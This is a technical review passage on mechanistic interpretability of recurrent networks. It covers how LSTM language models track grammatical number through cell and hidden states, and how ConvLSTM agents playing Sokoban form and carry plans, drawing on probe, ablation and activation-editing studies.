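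Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, reached unit 1150 by a different method. They gave the same network identical words after two different beginnings and measured how quickly each unit's activity became the same in both runs. For about 70% of upper-layer units, the difference halved in under three words. Unit 1150 took about seven, and it had more strong connections to other units' input and forget gates than any other unit in the layer.

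The number units had a timescale of only about three words, which looks short for units that carry information over a distance, but this doesn't have to mean that they leak. The identical words followed a comma and the word "and", where a new clause often brings a new subject, so a number unit should replace its value there.

Chien and colleagues found that units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections to gates. This pattern did not appear in a GRU or in an LSTM with 100 units per layer. The layout around unit 1150 may therefore be specific to larger networks, or even to this one.

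### Units that follow the latest noun

The network can handle short sentences without either number unit, so it must also represent number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell states of all the other units at the subject, then applied it at later words. They used sentences in which the second noun had the opposite number. The classifier worked for several words, but by the second noun it was wrong almost every time because the other units had switched to that noun's number.

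They identified ten such short-range units in the upper layer. Ablating all ten reduced the network's performance on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten. These units also have a cell state, but they overwrite it at every noun, so having a cell state isn't enough to give a unit a long memory.

Lakretz and colleagues also found that the two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units outweighed them. If so, the memory is intact, and the error arises when the output layer adds up the units' contributions.

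### Reading number from every part of the network

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes on the same network. They ran it over 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and recorded c, h and the three gates in both layers at each word. They then trained a separate probe on each of these ten sets of activations to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. The table shows average accuracy across words, first for sentences in which the network preferred the correct verb and then for those in which it preferred the wrong one:

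| Part | Lower layer, correct | Lower layer, wrong | Upper layer, correct | Upper layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state c | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

In the upper layer, the probes could read number from h almost as well as from c, so number was already available outside c before the verb. But as the holding and rewriting units showed, we can't infer from similar probe accuracy which copy the next step uses.

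The gate results point the same way. An LSTM without peepholes computes its gates from the current input and the old h, so number can't reach them directly from c. For the upper layer, the current input is the lower layer's h, from which a probe could read number with an accuracy of only 0.74. Yet the upper layer's gates gave 0.86 or 0.87. Some of that information probably arrived from the upper layer's own h, through the feedback path. (The gates might also have made the number easier for a probe to pick up, so this isn't conclusive.)

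Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe on the upper layer's cell state for each word position and tested each at all the others. The probes for the subject and the verb did poorly at other positions, while those for the words in between worked well at one another's positions. They conclude that the network uses a short-lived code around the subject and a more stable one afterwards.

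This seems to conflict with Lakretz and colleagues' finding that the two number units keep a steady value, but the short-range units probably explain the difference. At the subject, many units represent the number of the noun just read, so a probe trained there can rely on them, and it fails once they change. A probe trained a few words later has to rely on the units that still hold the subject's number. The strong form predicts that a probe will find the value in c in the same form at every step. That is roughly true of units 776 and 988, but not of c as a whole.

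In another comparison, they trained probes on one part of the network and tested them on another, using activations from the fourth word after the subject. The upper layer's c and h encoded number in similar ways. We would expect this if the output gates were open, since h is then a squashed copy of c.

The two studies disagree more seriously about the network's mistakes. Giulianelli and colleagues found that, in sentences the network got wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject and fell below chance after a noun with the opposite number. They infer that the network often stores the subject's number badly from the start. Lakretz and colleagues found the number intact in the long-range units. The disagreement may come from the sentences, which Giulianelli's group took from Wikipedia and Lakretz's group generated from short templates. The probes may also have given too much weight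 to the short-range units. Testing the probes on units 776 and 988 alone, in the same sentences the network got wrong, would help settle the disagreement.

### Correcting the state after the subject

Giulianelli and colleagues also used their probes to change the network's behaviour. They paused the network just after the subject and had the probes predict the verb's number from h and c in each layer. They then moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced each probe's error, before letting the network process the rest of the sentence as usual.

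| Test sentences | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The nonsense variants keep the grammar of the originals but replace the words with random ones of the same type. The gain on the originals is three more correct sentences out of only 41, and the gain on the nonsense variants is 18 more out of 369. The change had little effect on how well the network predicted the other words, and later probes could still detect it, even in the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

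The 2024 review *Language Models as Models of Language* treats this experiment as evidence that the network uses its encoding of number to choose the verb. That seems right, and the probes alone could not have shown it. But the researchers changed c and h together, so we can't tell which of the two changes lasted.

This is harder to predict because they made the edit right after the subject, when the input gate is still partly open. A change to h at that point could alter the next candidate and end up in c. At later words, a closed input gate would keep a change in h out of the number units' c. An experimenter could separate the two states by editing only one of them, a word or two later. If the account of the number units is right, an edit to their c should then last until the verb, while an edit to their h should mostly fade.

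### Following the number from subject to verb

Lu and colleagues came closer to separating the two paths. They started with a word vector halfway between the subject's singular and plural forms, moved it gradually towards the actual form, and measured how much the correct verb's score rose relative to the wrong verb's. They then used the chain rule of calculus to divide this total effect among all the routes through the network.

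The same route ranked highest in every type of sentence. Grammatical number enters the lower layer's candidate and passes through that layer's c and h into the upper layer's candidate. It then enters the upper layer's c, where it stays from word to word until it passes through h to the output. The two most influential units on this route were again 776 and 988. They were also the most influential in sentences with no words between subject and verb, so the name "long-range unit" may be too narrow.

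In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets", the top route of 6,946 carried only about 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones. Gradients can also understate the feedback path, as they do in the rewriting unit.

A further experiment avoids that weakness. Lu and colleagues replaced chosen gates and candidates with their averages over all sentences, so that these parts could no longer carry information about any particular sentence. The table shows the share of correct verbs:

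| What can still vary with the sentence | Noun in between | Noun and adverb in between |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87% | 96% |
| Only the candidates at the subject | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the candidates at the subject | 51% | 55% |
| Everything except the candidates at the other noun | 93% | 99% |

The second row matters most for c and h. Once the network has read the subject, every gate and candidate has the same value in all sentences. The contents of h therefore can't affect the next step, so the subject's number can reach the verb only along the cell path. The network still chose the correct verb about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

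So the cell path alone can carry the number, though less reliably than the whole network. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect information that normally travels through h, and some probably comes from averaging the gates. The singular unit's input gate, for example, normally opens for singular subjects and closes for plural ones, but averaging leaves it half open for both. Imposing each sentence's own gate values would remove this problem, but those values also contain information about the subject's number, so the test would no longer isolate the cell path.

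The last row fits the picture of interference. Without the second noun's contribution, the network did better than the full model.

### Two subjects at once

With so few long-range units, the network should have trouble storing the number of two subjects at once. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) gives the example "the kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired". The long-range units store "singular" at "kid" and still hold it when "dogs" arrives, and the short-range units soon switch from the number of "dogs" to that of "toy". Both kinds of unit therefore favour the wrong form, "likes", when the network has to choose between "like" and "likes". The stored number of "kid" becomes useful at "is".

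In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian. They used Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network and trained 19 more that differed only in their starting weights. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit showed the same sequence of gate settings as the English number units, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. On average, removing the two most important units reduced accuracy to chance when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. The researchers also found similar units for grammatical gender.

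Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the LSTM's gates make a network more likely to store a simple feature, such as grammatical number, in one or a few units, because each gate acts directly on the contents of a single unit.

The prediction about nested sentences also held. Gulordava and colleagues' Italian network made almost no errors when one subject and verb followed another, because the number unit could reset between the two pairs. In nested sentences with a noun before the inner verb, the network did better than chance on the outer verb, but when the two subjects differed in number, it got the inner verb wrong more often than right. The 61 Italian speakers who took a similar test also found the inner verb harder, but stayed slightly above chance.

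An error rate worse than chance says something about h as well as about storage capacity. If the number unit had closed its output gate at the inner verb and reopened it for the outer one, the outer subject's number would have stayed out of the way. Lakretz and colleagues instead attribute the errors to that number, and their plots of the main number unit's hidden state show it throughout the outer dependency. This unit held a value well but did not hide it when hiding would have helped. (In some of the test sentences, the noun just before the inner verb also had the wrong number, so the exposed value needn't explain every error.)

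A single unit can store the grammatical number of more than one noun if the training task requires it. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained networks on an artificial language with many nested sentences. In one LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of three nouns, and its activity separated singular from plural for the relevant noun shortly before each verb. To keep all three in one cell, the network would have to combine each new noun's number with the value already stored, which counts as computing in the cell state c under the strict definition.

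The same paper tested six kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs and simple RNNs. All six handled longer distances between subject and verb than those in the training data, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. Carrying number over a longer gap therefore doesn't require separate cell and hidden states, at least in this artificial language.

### Later work

Research on agreement in LSTMs slowed as transformers replaced them, and no later study seems to have swapped c and h separately in one of these language models. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, retrained the same two-layer design on French and tested whether adjectives and participles agreed in gender with a distant noun. Adding more neutral words in between did not lower accuracy. With a noun of the other gender in between, the network did worse on plural phrases, where the article "les" gives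 no clue to gender, than on singular ones with "le" or "la". The network may therefore have stored the article's gender as well as the noun's. The study measured only the network's predictions, so we can't tell from it which state stored the gender.

Transformers have no cell state. Their attention layers can use the activations for "boys" directly at the verb, so the number doesn't have to be copied forward through every word in between. Jumelet ran the English tests on three transformers, which generally scored higher than the LSTM. For "the boy near the cars", BERT scored 93.3% and the LSTM 87.2%. The comparison is a little uneven because these transformers also had access to the words after the verb. They did less well when a name came between the subject and the verb, as in "the women near John remember", where DistilRoBERTa scored 32.4% and the LSTM 68.9%.

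Some of the LSTM findings have counterparts in transformers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports that a transformer's choice of verb form also depends on a linear encoding of the subject's number. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) found that the transformers of that time had the same kind of failure on nested sentences as LSTMs. Transformers have no cell state or output gate, so neither can be the cause of their failure.

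## Planning in ConvLSTM agents that play Sokoban

An agent in the corridor mazes has to remember a sign it can no longer see. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the whole board stays visible, so an agent never has to remember where anything is. It can still benefit from carrying information forward, because working out a solution may take more than one step. The information worth keeping is mainly its unfinished plan, which it has to store and revise at the same time.

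### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor, here 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes any box in the way, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one move can make the level unsolvable.

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the weights so that the network collects more reward over time. In these versions of Sokoban, the agent gets 1 for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

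Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agent, or DRC, in 2019. It is built from ConvLSTMs, which are LSTMs whose states are grids and whose weights are convolutions. Each layer's cell state c and hidden state h have 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, so if it plans, it learned to do so from the rewards.

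The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack three times before each action, which makes nine layers of computation per action. Each run is called a tick, and all three ticks take the same board as input. The top layer's h feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick, and each layer also receives the average and maximum of its own h over the board. After the third tick, a small network turns the top layer's h into an action, and every layer's c and h carry over to the first tick of the next step.

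Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) on 900,000 levels and found that letting it run for six steps without moving, before its first action, raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also walks in circles before it commits to a push, which gives it extra time. A probe's reading of the plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other steps.

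### An output gate that can be negative

A follow-up paper on the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, writes out the update. In a shorter notation, each layer does the following at every tick:

$$i = \tanh(W_i * z + b_i)$$
$$j = \sigma(W_j * z + b_j)$$
$$f = \sigma(W_f * z + b_f)$$
$$o = \tanh(W_o * z + b_o)$$
$$c_{\text{new}} = f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j$$
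$$h_{\text{new}} = o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})$$

The star denotes convolution, and z stacks three grids: the encoded board, the h of the layer below, and the layer's own h from the previous tick. The bottom layer uses the top layer's h from the previous tick in place of the h of a layer below.

Here i is the candidate and j is the input gate, unlike in the usual notation. The output gate o uses tanh instead of the usual sigmoid, so it can be negative.

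In a standard LSTM, h always has the same sign as c. In these agents, the output gate also affects the sign of h, so new information can enter h without first entering c. A channel could even hold a positive or negative sign in h while its c stays the same, like the earlier unit that stores one bit in h alone.

The equations also limit how a plan can spread over the board. The cell path multiplies each entry of the old c by its own forget gate, so it can't move information from one square to another. The convolutions, which act on h, can move it because they compute each square's new value from that square and its neighbours. So if the agent works out a route square by square, the growing route has to pass through h.

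### Reading the plan from the cell state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for a plan in its cell state. For each square, they trained one probe to predict whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction, and another to predict whether a box would be pushed off it again and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never". Its only input was the 32 channels of c at that square, taken after the last tick of a step.

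Most squares play no further part in a level, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The table therefore gives F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the five answers. A perfect probe would score 1. The baseline probe reads the picture of the same square instead of the cell state.

| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
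|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next move onto the square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

When the probes read a 3-by-3 patch of squares, the baselines rose to 0.46 and 0.52, while the scores from c rose by less than 0.1. The agent therefore seems to keep the plan for each square mostly at that square. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first ticks of a level, these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

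Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, to see whether the plan improves with time. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate over these ticks in all three layers.

Another test used levels with a box and its target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps. The plan has to extend backward from the far end before the agent can detect that the direct push is a mistake, which takes longer in a longer corridor.

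The extra ticks span several steps, so the network must carry the growing plan from one step to the next. The probes don't show which state carries it, because Bush and colleagues probed only the cell state c. A network that discarded c and rebuilt it from the hidden state h at every tick would give the same probe results.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then edited the cell state c. A probe has one vector of 32 weights for each answer, and adding the vector for "right" to c at some square makes the probe more likely to output "right" for that square. If the agent uses the same information as the probe, the edit should change its route.

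They designed levels with a short and a long route, on which the unedited agent always took the short one. In some levels the choice was about where the agent would walk, and in others about where it would push a box. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random vectors of similar size for comparison:

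| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, probably because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent leave it. Their success also varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's route. The advantage over random vectors is clearest for box routes in layer 3. It is much smaller for box routes in layer 1, although a probe could decode the plan there about as well.

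Editing c to add the right directions also let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed. These were among 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked when it had no extra time. So the plan in c can affect what the agent does, which the probes alone couldn't show.

It is less clear that c was storing the plan. The appendix gives pseudocode that adds the vectors to c at every time step, but it doesn't specify the tick or whether the edit comes before or after the network computes h. The paper says only of the corridor levels that the edits were repeated at every tick. If the edit comes first, the new h contains it too, and the next tick could pick it up from either state. Because the edits were repeated, the experiment also doesn't measure how long a single edit to c lasts.

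Taufeeque and colleagues had edited c and h together in their 2024 experiments, using probes that read both states. Their box probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, and edits based on it produced at least one of the possible alternative moves in 82.5% of cases. When they stopped editing, however, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead. This fits a plan that the agent keeps revising better than one it writes once and then holds until it is needed. (They edited only the current square of the agent, box or target, so the rest of the old plan may also have pulled the agent back.)

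### Plan channels in the hidden state

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) studied h and often didn't need probes, because many of its individual channels have a readable meaning. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry parts of the plan for boxes or for the agent. The other 37 mark the next action, targets and other objects, or have no clear meaning.

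To test whether the agent relies on these channels to remember its plan, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the board and the remaining channels. The channel could still respond to the current board, but it could no longer bring its own content from earlier steps. They tried this on levels of medium difficulty:

| Channels whose old value they cleared | Drop in solve rate |
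|---|---|
| All 59 plan channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 plan channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The last two rows clear the same number of channels, so the difference between them comes from what the channels contain. This is fairly strong evidence that the old values of h matter for planning. The description doesn't mention clearing the matching channels of c. If they were left alone, c did not contain a good enough backup to prevent the loss.

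The agent kept over 40% of its original solve rate without any of the old plan channels. It may have rebuilt short plans from the board within a step, or recovered some information from the other channels or the cell state.

Changing the plan channels also changed the agent's actions. Edits to the box channels made the agent take an alternative move in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the earlier box probe. For the channels for the agent's own movements, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Some of the failures are expected, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included all steps.

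A level can require pushes in different directions from the same square, such as first right, then down 20 steps later. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, for pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. A long-term channel holds "down" at the square while a short-term channel holds "right". Once the agent has pushed the first box to the right, "down" appears in a short-term channel too.

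Taufeeque and colleagues traced this transfer to the gates of the short-term "down" channel. The long-term channel pushes the output gate open throughout, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the input gate closed until "right" disappears. Suppose the candidate is 0.9, the output gate is 0.8 and nothing is left of the old c. With the input gate at 0.05, c is 0.045 and h is about 0.04. When "right" disappears and the input gate rises to 0.95, c becomes about 0.86 and h about 0.55.

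This network therefore separates long-term from short-term information, but it does so between different channels of h. On the usual account, the distant push would be in c and the immediate push in h.

### How the plan grows and shrinks

To build a plan, the network first marks a few squares around boxes, targets and the agent. The convolutions on h then extend these marks. Suppose a box is in column 2 of a clear row and its target is in column 6, so the agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first marks "box right" at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target. One convolution then copies the first mark a square to the right and the second a square to the left, which fills in columns 3 and 4 and completes the route.

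Other convolutions let a route turn a corner, for example by copying activity from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so the agent turns mostly when the straight route is blocked. Because every layer has such convolutions, a route can grow by several squares within one step.

The network also has to abandon routes that lead nowhere. When a route runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative at that square. The same convolutions that extend a route then carry the negative value back along it, square by square, which weakens the plan until another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive on a 20 by 20 level, the agent planned a route through the wall.

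They repeated this edit on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The lower figure is partly to be expected, because negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as settling conflicts between directions. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

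By the strict definition, all of this is computing, because each value changes as a function of its neighbours. The old h supplies the values, the convolutions combine them, and the result ends up in the new h. The same process maintains the plan from tick to tick. On boards much larger than those in training, plans faded after about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 made the plans last longer and let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares instead of 15 by 15. We would expect this if the network keeps rewriting the plan through its weights, as the rewriting unit does with its bit. A value held in c by an open forget gate would last without the stronger weights.

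### Averaging the cell state and the gates

The clearest comparison of c and h comes from an appendix to the 2025 paper. At the first tick of every step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one part of the network with its average, in all layers at once:

| Part replaced by its average | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | 2.66% |
| Cell state | 21.28% |
| Candidate | 100% |
| Input gate | 100% |
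| Output gate | 100% |
| Hidden state | 100% |

The agent solved no levels when the hidden state h or any gate except the forget gate was averaged, but it kept almost four fifths of its solve rate when the cell state c was averaged.

The averaged c must be the old cell state that enters the tick, not the new one the tick produces. The candidate affects the rest of the network only through the new c, so averaging the new c should do about as much damage as averaging the candidate. The result for c is therefore about what the cell path carries over from the previous step.

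Averaging the forget gate fixes the share of the old cell state c that the agent keeps, so c can still pass on a plan. The result therefore shows that the agent can mostly do without keeping more of c in some places than in others, but it doesn't show that the agent can do without the cell path.

From these results, Taufeeque and colleagues simplify the update to

$$c_{\text{new}} \approx \mu + i \odot j$$
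$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

where μ is the average forget gate times the average old cell state. It is the same for every level, so it carries no information about the plan. Each tick builds c almost from scratch, using a candidate and an input gate that both depend on the old h. In this approximation, the layer has only one state that carries anything forward, namely h, and c is an intermediate result.

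Either form of the claim predicts roughly the opposite, that cutting c would destroy most of the long-lived information and that briefly cutting h would do much less harm. But two features of the experiment may make the contrast look larger than it is.

The hidden state h has many more uses than the cell state c. A layer's h goes to the layer above, the top layer's h goes to the bottom layer, and the summaries of the whole board also come from h. Averaging h therefore disrupts communication between layers as well as memory, and the average may be a value the network never produces. A complete failure would be unsurprising even if h stored nothing. The experiment that cleared single channels avoids most of this problem, so its 57.6% drop is the better measure of how much the agent depends on the old plan in h.

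A 21% loss is substantial. The agent seems to need the old c for roughly one in five of the levels it would normally solve. The paper doesn't describe which levels these are. If they were mostly levels with long solutions, c might hold distant parts of the plan after all. The averaging could also have disturbed the network without removing anything it needed, in which case the true contribution of c would be smaller than 21%.

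The test also covers only the boundary between steps, because the second and third ticks ran normally. The old c may matter more within a step.

### Where the cell state does accumulate

The LSTM's cell state and hidden state divide storing from computing in a few channels. After planning the whole level, the network has to extract the one action to take now. Four channels, one for each direction, mark the next move at the agent's square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these channels' forget gates matter.

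In these channels, the forget gate is pushed towards 1 at the agent's square. Plans for other directions counteract this, so the gate stays open only in the channel for the agent's intended move. In that channel, each tick adds to the existing value of c. Suppose c starts at 0 and the network adds 0.5 at every tick. With a forget gate of 0.9, c goes from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to about 1.36. With a forget gate of 0.1, it goes from 0.5 to 0.55 and then barely changes. After three ticks, tanh(c) is 0.88 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, so the intended direction stands out.

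Another four channels take the maximum over the board and spread the winning direction to every square, where the final network reads it. Edits to the first four channels made the agent take a different action in 98.9% of cases, and edits to the second four did so in 99.7%.

Adding up evidence in this way is computing in c, as in the counting networks. This information about the next action is also among the shortest-lived in the agent, because it is out of date once the agent acts. But the plan for the next 50 steps seems to depend mostly on h.

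### Reconciling the cell-state and hidden-state results

Bush and colleagues could read the agent's plan from the cell state (c) and change the agent's behaviour by editing c. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent performs almost as well when c is erased between steps. These findings are compatible if c carries the plan within a tick and the hidden state (h) carries it between ticks.

On this account, the network uses the old h in each tick to compute the candidate and the gates, uses these to compute a new c, and then computes the new h from c and the output gate. The plan passes from one h to the next through c. A probe that reads c at the end of the tick finds a complete plan because the network has just written it there. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that c and h look very similar, as we would expect if the network keeps rebuilding each from the other.

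A successful edit to the cell state c also wouldn't show that c normally stores the plan between steps. If Bush and colleagues changed c before the network computed the hidden state h, the change entered h at once, and h could carry it forward. If they changed c afterwards, the change could reach the next step only through the forget gate. With a gate of 0.3, for instance, 30% of the added vector would reach the next c, and since they repeated the edit at every step, that might be enough to redirect the agent.

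I think this is the most likely explanation, but it combines results from two agents. The agent in the 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps on coloured images with one pixel per square. Bush and colleagues' agent trained for 250 million steps on input that labelled each square as a wall, a box, a target and so on, and its penalty for each step was ten times smaller. Its description omits the gate equations, so its output gate may be an ordinary sigmoid. In that case, less of the plan could bypass c, and c might matter more.

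Taufeeque and colleagues also found plan channels, convolutions that extend routes, and competition between directions in four more separately trained networks of the same design, each with between two and five long-term channels and at least 26 short-term ones. But they don't report averaging c in those networks, so the figure of 21% comes from a single training run.

Swapping the states between runs would test the account directly. On a board with two equally good routes, a researcher could push one run towards the first route and another towards the second, then exchange only c or only h at the end of a step. Since both runs would see the same board, the route the agent took afterwards would show which state had carried the plan. Exchanging the states between two ticks of the same step would test the boundaries that the averaging experiment left out.

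### Carrying the state or starting afresh

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of ConvLSTM agents to test how much carrying state between steps helps in Sokoban. One version carried its state from step to step as usual. The other started every step with the cell state c at zero and no hidden state h from the step before. Neither version used repeated ticks, so the board passed through the layers only once per step.

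They varied the number of layers under three budgets for the computation in each step, with fewer layers leaving room for wider ones. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new levels that the agents solved after 50 million training steps, averaged over three runs:

| Layers | Small budget, carried | Small budget, reset | Medium budget, carried | Medium budget, reset | Large budget, carried | Large budget, reset |
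|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 3.2 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 30.5 | 96.2 | 39.0 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 96.7 | 68.9 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 74.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

Single-layer agents that carried their state from step to step solved most levels, while those that reset it at each step solved almost none. The carried state let the agent continue a computation that one layer could not finish in one step. It probably did not supply missing facts about the board, since both kinds of agent saw the whole board at every step. Agents that reset their state had to finish planning within each step and needed many more layers to do well.

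Probes on two of the agents that carried their state, one with two layers and one with four, also support this. The four-layer agent started with more complete plans, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps, and both solved nearly the same number of levels.

Agents trained without the carried state solved up to 93% of these levels, so Sokoban doesn't strictly require a memory. The DRC's complete failure with an averaged h therefore shows how much that one trained network relies on h, since a network trained without the carried state can learn another solution. The comparison is rough because the DRC's test levels were harder.

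Since the reset removes c and h together, we can't tell from this comparison which of them the agents need. Anokhin and colleagues come closer to an answer with a second kind of agent, which replaces the ConvLSTMs with simpler gated convolutions and has no cell state. They compare two versions that differ only in whether the final activations of one step feed into the first layer of the next. The agents that received this feedback again reached their best performance with fewer layers. So an agent can learn to continue its planning from step to step with a single carried state.
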